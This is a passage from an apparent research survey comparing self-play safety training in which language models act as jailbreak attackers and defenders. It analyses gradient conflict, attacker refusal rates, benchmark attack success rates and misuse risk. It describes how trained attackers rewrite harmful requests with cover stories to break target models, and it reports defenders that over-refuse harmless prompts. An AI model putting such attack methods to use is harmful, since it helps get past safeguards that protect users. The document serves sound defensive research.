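Suppose one weight, $w$, represents a general willingness to write harmful text and affects both roles. The attacker also has its own weight, $a$, and the defender has $d$. The attacker writes a real attack, instead of refusing the task, with probability $\sigma(w + a)$, where $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability. The defender gives a harmful answer to a real attack with probability $\sigma(w + d)$. A successful attack gives the attacker a reward of 1 and the defender a reward of $-1$.

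At the start, the attacker writes a real attack 90% of the time and the defender complies with half of them. We then train only the defender. The gradient is the same for $w$ and $d$, so both fall at the same rate. When the log-odds of a harmful answer have dropped from 0 to −4, the defender complies with 1.8% of attacks. Half of that drop comes from $w$, which also lowers the attacker's log-odds of writing a real attack by 2, so it writes one 55% of the time, although nothing rewarded it for refusing. With separate weights, it would still write one 90% of the time.

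Conversely, an attacker step raises $w$ and $a$, which makes the defender more willing to give harmful answers. The cosine between the two gradients is −0.5 in this model, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). If the gradients are equally long, interference halves each role's progress against a fixed opponent.

This slows training but doesn't leave it permanently stuck. Raising $a$ by 2 brings the attacker back to 90% and leaves the defender unchanged, so the model can still learn to attack well in one role and refuse in the other. However, the attacker gets very little training signal to improve when the defender complies only 1.8% of the time.

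Self-RedTeam's faithfulness term also discourages the attacker from refusing, but only for harmful seeds. With every reward size set to 1 and the format term left out, a failed attack on a harmful seed earns −2 + 1 = −1. If the attacker refuses the task instead, its refusal goes to the defender as the prompt. WildGuard labels it harmless and the defender replies politely, so the attacker earns −2 − 1 = −3. With a harmless seed, a failed rewrite and a refusal both earn −1, so refusing carries no extra penalty for an attacker that can't beat the defender.

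### Attackers that refuse to attack

Liu and colleagues measured refusals by the attacker in each of their five models. They sampled 3,000 to 5,000 rewriting tasks per model from three points in the second half of training and used another language model to count the refusals.

| Starting model | Attacker's refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,144 of 4,527 | 25.27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, abliterated | 339 of 4,705 | 7.21% |
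| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3,121 | 0.10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 of 4,691 | 0.04% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5 of 4,698 | 0.11% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that safety can "leak" into the attacker through the shared parameters, but they also blame Llama's known tendency to over-refuse. Results from the standard Llama model can't separate these explanations, because it may have refused just as often before self-play began. Liu and colleagues also credit training with lowering the refusal rate from 25.27% to 7.21%, but those figures come from two different starting models, both measured during self-play, so they don't show a fall over time.

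The abliterated model gives better evidence of leakage. It refused only 1.4% of the toxic requests in OR-Bench before training and 84.6% afterwards. Because the model rarely refused before training, the attacker probably acquired most of its 7.21% refusal rate during self-play, while the defender was learning to refuse. Counting the attacker's refusals at step 0 would test this directly.

Liu and colleagues also compare two trained copies of Llama at about step 200. In one, the attacker reasoned about how to reframe a harmful seed but then refused to rewrite it, and it also refused to rewrite the harmless question about the rise of the Khmer Rouge. The other copy refused neither. The copy whose attacker refused had a lower ASR on WildJailbreak (26.2% against 33.2%) and answered fewer disguised harmless prompts (80.8% against 84.4%). A lower willingness to write harmful text, shared by both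 roles, would produce this pattern. But across eight such copies the standard deviations were about 8 points for the ASR and 7 for harmless prompts, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

The Qwen models show that the defender can learn to refuse more without the attacker refusing too. Self-play raised Qwen2.5-14B's refusal rate on OR-Bench's toxic requests from 89.3% to 98.5%, yet its attacker almost never refused. This model already refused most plainly harmful requests before training, whereas the abliterated Llama had to relearn refusal almost from nothing, which gave refusal more opportunity to spread from defender to attacker.

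### How strongly the gradients conflict

La Malfa and colleagues measured the conflict directly in their later work on mosaic attacks. They had Qwen3.6-35B-A3B play both roles in conversations based on 250 harmful goals and 250 harmless prompts. For each conversation, they calculated the cosine between the gradients that the two roles would apply to the shared weights.

| Gradients compared | Mean cosine |
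|---|---|
| Same conversation, harmful goal | −0.010 |
| Same conversation, harmless prompt | −0.007 |
| Same conversation, harmful goal, reward only for the final verdict | −0.057 |
| Different conversations, harmful goals | +0.001 |
| Same conversation, rewards removed | +0.059 |

In the last row, each role only makes its own text more likely. Two unrelated gradients of this size would typically have a cosine within about 0.003 of zero. The conflict is real, since the cosine was negative in 66% of conversations, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

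The interference is also small. If both gradients have the same length, a cosine of −0.010 reduces each role's first-order progress against a fixed opponent by 1%, and −0.057 reduces it by about 6%, compared with 50% at the toy model's cosine of −0.5. The reduction is larger for the role with the shorter gradient. An attacker with a gradient one tenth as long as the defender's would make 10% less progress at a cosine of −0.010.

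La Malfa and colleagues attribute the conflict to the opposed rewards, not to similarity between the two roles' text, but their figures suggest that both are needed. An attack and the response to it usually concern the same subject, so making one more likely tends to make the other more likely too. Opposite rewards make one more likely and the other less likely, which turns a small positive overlap (+0.059) into a negative one of about the same size (−0.057).

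This would also explain why the conflict disappears between different conversations, where one attack's success has little to do with another defence's failure. The difference matters because each training update combines many conversations. A batch of 128 contains 128 pairs of gradients from the same conversation and 16,256 pairs from different ones. If all the gradients have the same length, the measured averages add up to about −1.3 for the same-conversation pairs and +15 for the different-conversation pairs. The +0.001 average for different conversations may be zero, in which case the conflict stays at about 1%. Neither case suggests that training would steadily weaken one of the roles.

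These measurements come from a model that had not yet trained on its own games with shared weights, and the conflict might grow during such training. La Malfa and colleagues also calculated the updates that the shared weights would have received from a pair of trained adapters, and found a cosine of −0.005 between them on harmful goals, about half the original figure. Because those adapters had trained separately, this result doesn't rule out the conflict growing when both roles train the same weights.

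### A baseline for each role

Even when the average gradients barely conflict, a single batch can give a noisy and damaging update. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained one policy to play both sides of tic-tac-toe, simplified poker and a negotiation game, aiming to improve reasoning rather than safety. They updated one set of weights with opposite rewards, which they warn can make training unstable.

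One role may win more often than the other, as in Self-RedTeam. If both roles' results were compared with one overall average, a typical update would lower the probability of what the model wrote in the weaker role, including sound reasoning. Over enough games these effects would cancel, because the updates push down every output in proportion to how often it occurs. In a batch of 128 they don't cancel fully, and the remaining noise also affects the stronger role because both roles use the same weights.

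SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average reward $b$ for each role in each game. After every game, it updates the average and subtracts it from the role's reward $R$:

$$b \leftarrow \alpha b + (1-\alpha)R, \qquad A = R - b.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how slowly the average changes. Models trained without separate averages began producing empty reasoning sections after about 200 steps, which the paper calls "thinking collapse". With separate averages, Qwen3-4B-Base trained for 400 steps on all three games, and its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%.

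Keeping a separate average reward for each role reduces noise without changing the expected gradient, so the improvement in SPIRAL suggests that noise, rather than the roles' opposed goals, caused the collapse. A shared policy can reduce this noise without separate weights. The result may not fully carry over to jailbreaks, because the two roles in tic-tac-toe are much more alike than attacker and defender.

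### Which attackers are stronger

La Malfa and colleagues compared attackers from Self-RedTeam with attackers from ABS, their own method, which uses two adapters on one frozen model. Each attacker rewrote 100 harmful requests, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the target gave substantive harmful help. Each attacker faced the original Qwen2.5 model in one test and the defender trained by the other method in a second, cross-play test. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

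| Attacker | Target | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared policy | Original model | 18 | 9 |
| Separate adapter | Original model | 35 | 24 |
| Shared policy | Adapter defender | 6 | 6 |
| Separate adapter | Shared-policy defender | 17 | 18 |

Against the original model, the adapter attackers led by 17 points at 3 billion parameters and 15 points at 7 billion. With 100 prompts, the margins of error are about 12 and 10 points, so the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain these gaps. Another training run might still produce different attackers.

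The cross-play results don't establish La Malfa and colleagues' conclusion that the shared-policy defender is much more permissive, because both the attacker and the defender change between the two pairings. At 7 billion parameters, the adapter attacker was 2.7 times as successful as the shared one against the same original model and 3 times as successful in cross-play, so stronger attacks account for most of the difference. At 3 billion, the ratio rises from 1.9 to 2.8, so a difference between the defenders could explain more of the gap. Testing each attacker against both defenders would separate the two effects.

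The attackers differ in more than whether they share weights with a defender. Self-RedTeam updates every weight in the model, whereas ABS trains small adapters with higher learning rates and, for these two sizes, fewer steps. ABS's attacks are also much longer, averaging 233 tokens against 59 at 3 billion parameters and 251 against 90 at 7 billion. The extra length leaves room for a cover story, which may be why they work better. At 14 billion parameters the averages are much closer (136 and 122), so that size would allow a fairer comparison.

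In GPT-5.4's comparison of the attacks, the 3-billion-parameter shared attacker often wrote advice on improving a prompt instead of a prompt, while the 7-billion-parameter one wrote coherent prompts that were often too short or too direct to hide their purpose. The smaller attacker's low success rate therefore comes partly from failing at the basic task. Interference could cause this failure, but so could the damage that full fine-tuning can do to a small model.

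The shared and adapter attackers covered a similar range of ideas, which suggests that sharing did not stop the attacker from exploring. From the smallest model to the largest, the similarity in meaning among attacks was 0.28, 0.24 and 0.21 for shared attackers and 0.31, 0.20 and 0.21 for adapter attackers, where lower means more varied. Shared attackers reused wording slightly more at every size.

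The comparison also lacks an untrained attacker, so we can't tell whether shared training made the model worse at attacking or only improved it less. La Malfa and colleagues included this baseline in the later mosaic work, which used separate adapters. On 1,040 harmful goals, the untrained attacker broke the original Qwen3.6-35B-A3B 18.6% of the time and the trained one 23.5%. Running the same test on a shared policy would be more informative than comparing two methods that differ in so many ways.

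Safety Self-Play shows that a model can share weights with its opponent and still learn to attack well. Its attacker succeeded on more than half of HarmBench's requests against two other models. Wang and colleagues used a different judge and different requests, so we can't determine which design produces stronger attackers by comparing their figures with these.

A cleaner experiment would compare one adapter trained for both roles with two half-rank adapters, one per role, so that both designs have the same number of trainable parameters. If the rewards, learning rates and number of steps also matched, a difference in performance against fixed opponents would be much easier to attribute to sharing weights.

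### Attack skill in the released model

Training the attacker can also interfere with the defender. In the toy model, a training step for the attacker makes the defender more willing to give harmful answers. Self-play beat defender-only training on most tests with disguised harmful prompts, so if this effect also occurs in real training, the benefit of practising against better attacks usually outweighs it. The standard Llama model's weaker results might be due to this interference or just to noise.

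The risk that someone will use a released defender to attack other models is a more practical concern. Liu and colleagues have published the attacker's instructions, so a user doesn't even have to guess a prompt. They acknowledge the risk and propose three safeguards:

- a system prompt that describes the attacker's instructions and tells the model to refuse requests that match them
- a safety classifier, such as LlamaGuard, that monitors inputs and outputs and stops harmful text while the model is writing it
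- controlled downloads, which require users to acknowledge the risks and agree to use the model only for legitimate purposes.

They warn that a system prompt can't reliably stop skilled users. Anyone with the weights can leave out the system prompt and the classifier, so both work only where the developer runs the model. An agreement may deter some people from misusing the model, but it can't prevent misuse.

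Liu and colleagues did not measure how well the finished defenders can still attack. La Malfa and colleagues' test gives some evidence, because a shared-policy attacker and defender are the same model. With the attacker's instructions, the Self-RedTeam models broke the original Qwen2.5 on 18% of requests at 3 billion parameters and 9% at 7 billion. PAIR, which needs no specially trained attacker, broke the same 7-billion-parameter model 30.5% of the time in Liu and colleagues' tests, although it used different requests and could revise its prompts. The Self-RedTeam models therefore seem to add limited risk. Safety Self-Play's much higher success rates suggest that some other shared policies add more.

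When leakage between the roles makes the attacker refuse a quarter of its tasks, the defender gets less practice, but the same refusals make the model harder to misuse after release. Developers could keep the self-play model private and use its attacks to train a fresh copy of the original model only as a defender. OpenAI did something similar when it trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. Training the fresh copy would require another run, and the copy would practise against stored attacks that don't adapt to it.

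## How the trained defenders compare

Four papers compare a defender from a shared policy with one from separate policies. La Malfa and colleagues, Wen and colleagues, and Paulus and colleagues each test their own separate-policy method against Self-RedTeam, and in most of their tests the separate-policy defender is safer. Wang and colleagues compare one-model and two-model versions of Safety Self-Play and find the one-model defender safer. Tan and colleagues did not test a version of TriPlay-RL with shared weights, so it adds no evidence either way. In all four comparisons the defenders may differ in more than whether they share weights, so we can't read the effect of sharing directly from the scores.

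### Two adapters against one shared policy

ABS, the two-adapter method, is the rival most similar to Self-RedTeam because it uses the same code, role instructions and training judge. La Malfa and colleagues ran the same tests on both defenders but don't say whether they retrained Self-RedTeam or used its released checkpoints. In the table, the first three columns of figures give the ASR on disguised harmful prompts. The other two give the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model answered and its average accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks. All figures are in per cent.

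| Qwen2.5 model | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | XSTest, harmless | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained | 28.2 | 94.9 | 24.1 | 96.0 | 74.5 |
| 3B, shared policy | 23.4 | 88.5 | 15.6 | 93.2 | 67.1 |
| 3B, two adapters | 12.2 | 72.1 | 8.8 | 95.2 | 73.8 |
| 7B, untrained | 27.9 | 89.7 | 23.4 | 91.2 | 85.0 |
| 7B, shared policy | 17.8 | 72.6 | 15.6 | 88.8 | 81.8 |
| 7B, two adapters | 16.9 | 75.6 | 15.6 | 88.4 | 84.7 |
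| 14B, untrained | 14.6 | 84.5 | 11.9 | 98.4 | 87.4 |
| 14B, shared policy | 11.6 | 66.1 | 5.6 | 96.8 | 87.8 |
| 14B, two adapters | 13.1 | 70.6 | 9.3 | 96.8 | 87.4 |

On WildGuardTest, the adapters lead by 11.2 points at 3 billion parameters and 0.9 at 7 billion, but trail by 1.5 at 14 billion. At the largest size, the shared policy is safer on all three benchmarks. The adapters lead at every size on only two of the safety tests, DAN and StrongREJECT. On DAN, a set of prompts that tell the model to play a character without restrictions, their lead shrinks from 28.3 points to 2.1. On StrongREJECT, a set of plain harmful requests, they resist more requests than the shared policy by 11.0 points at 3 billion parameters, 27.3 at 7 billion and 4.7 at 14 billion.

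The lead at the smallest size depends on the adapter's settings. The 3-billion-parameter figures come from a rank-32 adapter trained for 100 steps. At rank 16 with the same number of steps, the ASR on WildGuardTest was 19.6%, which cuts the lead from 11.2 points to 3.8. The main results use a different combination of rank and steps for each model size. If La Malfa and colleagues chose these combinations by their benchmark scores, the table overstates how well ABS performs.

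The two methods treat harmless requests almost alike. At 7 billion parameters, the shared policy complies with one more of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts than ABS does. La Malfa and colleagues claim that ABS improves on the untrained model's compliance at this size, citing a score of 91.5%, but two of their other tables give 88.4%. The higher figure equals the same defender's score for refusing XSTest's harmful prompts, so it may come from the wrong column.

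ABS has a clearer advantage in reasoning at the two smaller sizes. The 3-billion-parameter shared policy lost 7.4 points, more than half of that from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, where accuracy fell from 69.9% to 50.3%. The 14-billion-parameter adapter defender scores exactly the same as the untrained model on each of the five benchmarks, so either the adapter hardly affects these tasks or the test ran without it. Freezing the base model limits how much training can damage it, and a single adapter that played both roles would have the same protection.

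### One defender in four sets of tests

Published scores for the same model differ so much that we can't compare defenders across papers. The table shows the ASR, in per cent, that each group measured for Qwen2.5-7B before and after Self-RedTeam training. Liu and colleagues averaged results over three training runs, while the Wen and Paulus groups tested released checkpoints.

| Tested by | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | HarmBench |
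|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 30.3 → 17.9 | 86.4 → 48.9 | 27.8 → 16.1 |
| La Malfa and colleagues | 27.9 → 17.8 | 89.7 → 72.6 | 23.4 → 15.6 |
| Wen and colleagues | 36.5 → 25.5 | 70.1 → 44.2 | 36.3 → 23.7 |
| Paulus and colleagues | 38.6 → 22.0 | 69.6 → 41.1 | 31.6 → 16.8 |

The "before" figures all describe the same public model, so training can't explain why they span 20 points on WildJailbreak. Differences in judging account for some of the spread. Paulus and colleagues, for example, asked GPT-4o whether a response was harmful, not whether it was a refusal. Prompt templates and sampling settings can also change the results.

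La Malfa and colleagues' WildJailbreak figures are the most unusual. In their tests, Self-RedTeam lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR by 19%, compared with 37% to 43% in the other three papers. The 14-billion-parameter shared policy had an ASR of 66.1% in their tests and 37.2% in Liu and colleagues' own tests. This 28.9-point difference is more than six times the 4.5-point difference between the shared policy and the adapter defender.

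### Two full models against one

MAGIC, which trains two full models, has much lower attack success rates than Self-RedTeam. On WildGuardTest's disguised prompts, Wen and colleagues report 2.3% for MAGIC and 25.5% for Self-RedTeam with Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.9% and 6.5% with Qwen2.5-14B. At 7 billion parameters, MAGIC answered slightly fewer of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless prompts than Self-RedTeam (96.8% compared with 98.0%) but did better on XSTest. At 14 billion, it answered fewer harmless prompts on both tests, and its AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 31.0%, compared with 42.5% for Self-RedTeam.

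MAGIC was trained with Qwen3Guard, the same judge that scored these tests, while Self-RedTeam's checkpoints were trained with WildGuard. Wen and colleagues also used GPT-4o to judge responses to HarmBench's 320 plain harmful requests, so we can compare the two judges' ASRs (in per cent) on this set.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Judged by Qwen3Guard | Judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.0 | 25.6 |
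| Self-RedTeam | 4.7 | 19.4 |
| MAGIC | 1.9 | 13.4 |

The judges' scores are similar for the untrained model but differ for the trained ones. MAGIC still scores better than Self-RedTeam under a judge that wasn't used to train either of them, but both look much less safe. Differences between the two test set-ups might explain part of the change.

The comparison on Llama-3.1-8B is weaker still. Wen and colleagues copied Self-RedTeam's scores from Liu and colleagues' paper, where the untrained model had an ASR of 23.7% on WildGuardTest, compared with 18.7% in Wen and colleagues' own tests. They also give two figures for MAGIC on WildJailbreak, 14.7% in the main results and 28.1% in the ablations. Self-RedTeam's figure is 21.4%, so MAGIC appears safer only if the main result is used.

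In AdvGame's tests, separate models also did better on most measures. On WildGuardTest, AdvGame's Qwen2.5-7B defender had an ASR of 1.2%, compared with 22.0% for Self-RedTeam's shared policy. On Llama-3.1-8B, the ASRs were 2.1% and 9.8%. However, Self-RedTeam's Qwen defender answered more of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless prompts (98.4% against 94.4%), and its Llama defender was safer on DAN (32.3% against 42.0%).

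For Llama, Paulus and colleagues retrained Self-RedTeam from its public code, but their copy was much less helpful than the original, which makes it a doubtful baseline for helpfulness. Its AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 29.9% to 13.1%, whereas Liu and colleagues reported a fall from 24.7% to 21.4%. The copy answered 72.8% of disguised harmless prompts, compared with 93.6% in the original paper. Leaving out the supervised fine-tuning, which Liu and colleagues treat as optional, could explain at least the lower win rate.

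Adaptive attacks are a harder test because they search for weaknesses in the specific defender being tested. Both groups ran three of them against Self-RedTeam's Qwen2.5-7B checkpoint and against their own defenders. The table gives the ASR on HarmBench requests, in per cent.

| Defender | Tested by | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Wen and colleagues | 31.9 | 40.0 | 22.5 |
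| MAGIC | Wen and colleagues | 25.3 | 35.6 | 11.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | Paulus and colleagues | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 |
| AdvGame | Paulus and colleagues | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 |

MAGIC's lead is modest here, but it also beat Self-RedTeam under AutoDAN and a stronger variant of it, and under all five attacks when the models had 14 billion parameters. It did somewhat better against multi-turn attacks too. X-Teaming broke Self-RedTeam on 89.9% of harmful behaviours and MAGIC on 85.4%, when a single success in ten attempts counted as a break. AdvGame is far more robust than Self-RedTeam to the two attacks that write readable prompts, but not to GCG.

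### Low attack success without a better game

Two sets of ablations suggest that much of the advantage of MAGIC and AdvGame comes from something other than separate weights. Wen and colleagues trained one Qwen2.5-7B defender on plain harmful and harmless requests, with no attacker. Its ASR was 0.0% on WildGuardTest's disguised prompts and 2.9% on HarmBench's, lower than both Self-RedTeam and the full version of MAGIC. It achieved this partly by refusing half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Since MAGIC's training set-up can produce a very low ASR without any game, the low ASR isn't evidence that separate players help. The better evidence for the game is that the full method kept the ASR low while still answering harmless prompts.

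AdvGame's variants all use separate attacker and defender models, but some have a higher attack success rate (ASR) than Self-RedTeam and others a lower one. The table gives the ASR, in per cent, for Qwen2.5-7B on disguised harmful prompts.

| Method | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGame, full method | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| AdvGame, numerical scores and GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 |
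| AdvGame, no moving average | 19.9 | 49.5 |

Paulus and colleagues describe the GRPO variant as the closest to Self-RedTeam, but it still differs in using separate models, swapping the goals and learning from a larger judge. With these changes combined, it beats Self-RedTeam by only 1.9 points on HarmBench, where the full method leads by 12.1. On WildJailbreak, it leads by 18.8 points and the full method by 32.6. Some of that 18.8-point lead may come from separate weights, but the swapped goals and the judge could explain it equally well. Without the moving average, two separate models did worse than one shared policy on both benchmarks.

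### The comparisons side by side

Where a table cell has two values separated by a slash, the first is for the shared policy and the second is for the separate policies. Outcomes are attack success rates (%) on WildGuardTest's disguised prompts, except in the last row, which averages six attacks.

| Comparison | Base model | Trainable weights | Judge | Compute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
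| La Malfa and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, 7B, 14B | One full model / two adapters | WildGuard trained both | 8–16 / 5–20 GPU-hours | 23.4 / 12.2; 17.8 / 16.9; 11.6 / 13.1 |
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, 14B | One full model / two full models | Training: WildGuard / Qwen3Guard. Testing: Qwen3Guard | 4 / 8 GPUs | 25.5 / 2.3; 6.5 / 0.9 |
| Wen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | One full model / two full models | Training: WildGuard / Qwen3Guard. Testing: WildGuard | 4 / 8 GPUs | 9.4 / 1.2 |
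| Paulus and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | One full model / two full models | Training: WildGuard / Qwen2.5-32B. Testing: GPT-4o | 8–16 / up to 768 GPU-hours | 22.0 / 1.2 |
| Paulus and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | One full model / two full models | Training: WildGuard / Llama-3.3-70B. Testing: GPT-4o | 8–16 / up to 768 GPU-hours | 9.8 / 2.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | One full model / two full models | Same judge for both | Unclear | 2.0 / 6.2 |

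Wang and colleagues' comparison uses a single method, so it avoids most of the differences in the other rows. However, their shared model may have received more training updates or refused more often.

### What else could explain the gaps

Supervised fine-tuning puts Self-RedTeam at a disadvantage against MAGIC in safety tests. Wen and colleagues train MAGIC's defender by reinforcement learning alone, whereas the full version of Self-RedTeam is also fine-tuned to reproduce ordinary answers. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-14B, this fine-tuning added 2.6 points to the attack success rate on WildGuardTest, nearly half of MAGIC's 5.6-point lead at that size. It also helps explain why Self-RedTeam has the higher AlpacaEval 2 win rate.

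The rewards differ too. Qwen3Guard can label a response safe, unsafe or controversial, and MAGIC penalises controversial responses as harmful, which pushes its defender towards caution in borderline cases. MAGIC's formula includes a KL penalty, but Wen and colleagues set its weight to zero, so the defender isn't penalised for moving away from its starting model. Self-RedTeam keeps a small penalty. The choice of training judge probably matters less by itself, since Self-RedTeam's ASR on WildGuardTest fell by only 2.3 points when Liu and colleagues trained it with Qwen3Guard.

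The attacker's starting model matters most for Llama, where AdvGame used an abliterated attacker and Self-RedTeam's attacker often refused its tasks. That advantage comes from the choice of starting model rather than from updating the attacker and defender separately. It can't explain AdvGame's lead on Qwen2.5-7B, where attackers that share a model with the defender almost never refuse.

AdvGame also used 48 to 96 times as much compute as Self-RedTeam, and Paulus and colleagues tuned its settings extensively. Nobody has tested Self-RedTeam at that scale, so it is unclear whether more compute would improve it.

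Finally, chance differences between training runs could produce the smaller gaps. Among eight copies of the abliterated Llama, ASR on WildJailbreak had a standard deviation of about 8 points. If Qwen varies as much, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 11 points. Chance alone could then easily explain the 4.5-point gap between the 14-billion-parameter defenders in La Malfa and colleagues' tests, but AdvGame's 32.6-point lead would still be hard to attribute to chance.

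### An experiment that would isolate sharing

A fair test would train three versions of the same game:

- one full model that plays both roles
- two adapters on one frozen model
- two full models that start as identical copies.

All three versions would use the same seeds, role instructions, rewards, KL penalty and supervised fine-tuning for the defender. Qwen2.5-7B would be a good base model because its attacker rarely refuses, so no version would need a special attacker. Each version would need the same amount of learning-rate tuning, since a rate that suits one full model may not suit an adapter.

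In Self-RedTeam, each attack and each reply contributes to one update. With two full models, the attacks would update one model and the replies the other, so training would need more memory but about as much computation. Adapters need less computation per step because the frozen weights have no gradients, so the researchers should compare adapters with full models both after equal steps and after equal compute.

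Comparing one full model with two full models measures the effect of sharing, and comparing two full models with two adapters measures the effect of training fewer weights. La Malfa and colleagues' experiment changes both at once. A fourth version, with one adapter playing both roles, would show whether sharing has the same effect when few weights can change.

A shared model also learns from the attacker's turns, and Self-RedTeam has half as many of those as defender turns. If the shared model defends better than a separately trained defender, the researchers could give the separate defender 50% more turns of its own. If that closes the gap, the shared model benefited from extra practice and not from learning to attack.

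To test the finished defenders, the researchers would train new attackers against each one, with equal budgets. A judge that took no part in training should score the results, and people should check a sample.

The tests should also include harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. If one defender is safer but refuses more, the researchers could repeat the training with different sizes of refusal reward and compare the defenders' ASRs at equal rates of over-refusal.

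The experiment would also need repeated runs. With a standard deviation of 8 points between runs, about ten runs of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points in ASR. Detecting a 5-point difference with the same probability would take about 40 runs of each. If each run used as many GPU-hours as Self-RedTeam's, training all three versions ten times would take roughly 240 to 480 GPU-hours, excluding testing. That is less than the 768 GPU-hours Paulus and colleagues allowed for a single run of AdvGame.
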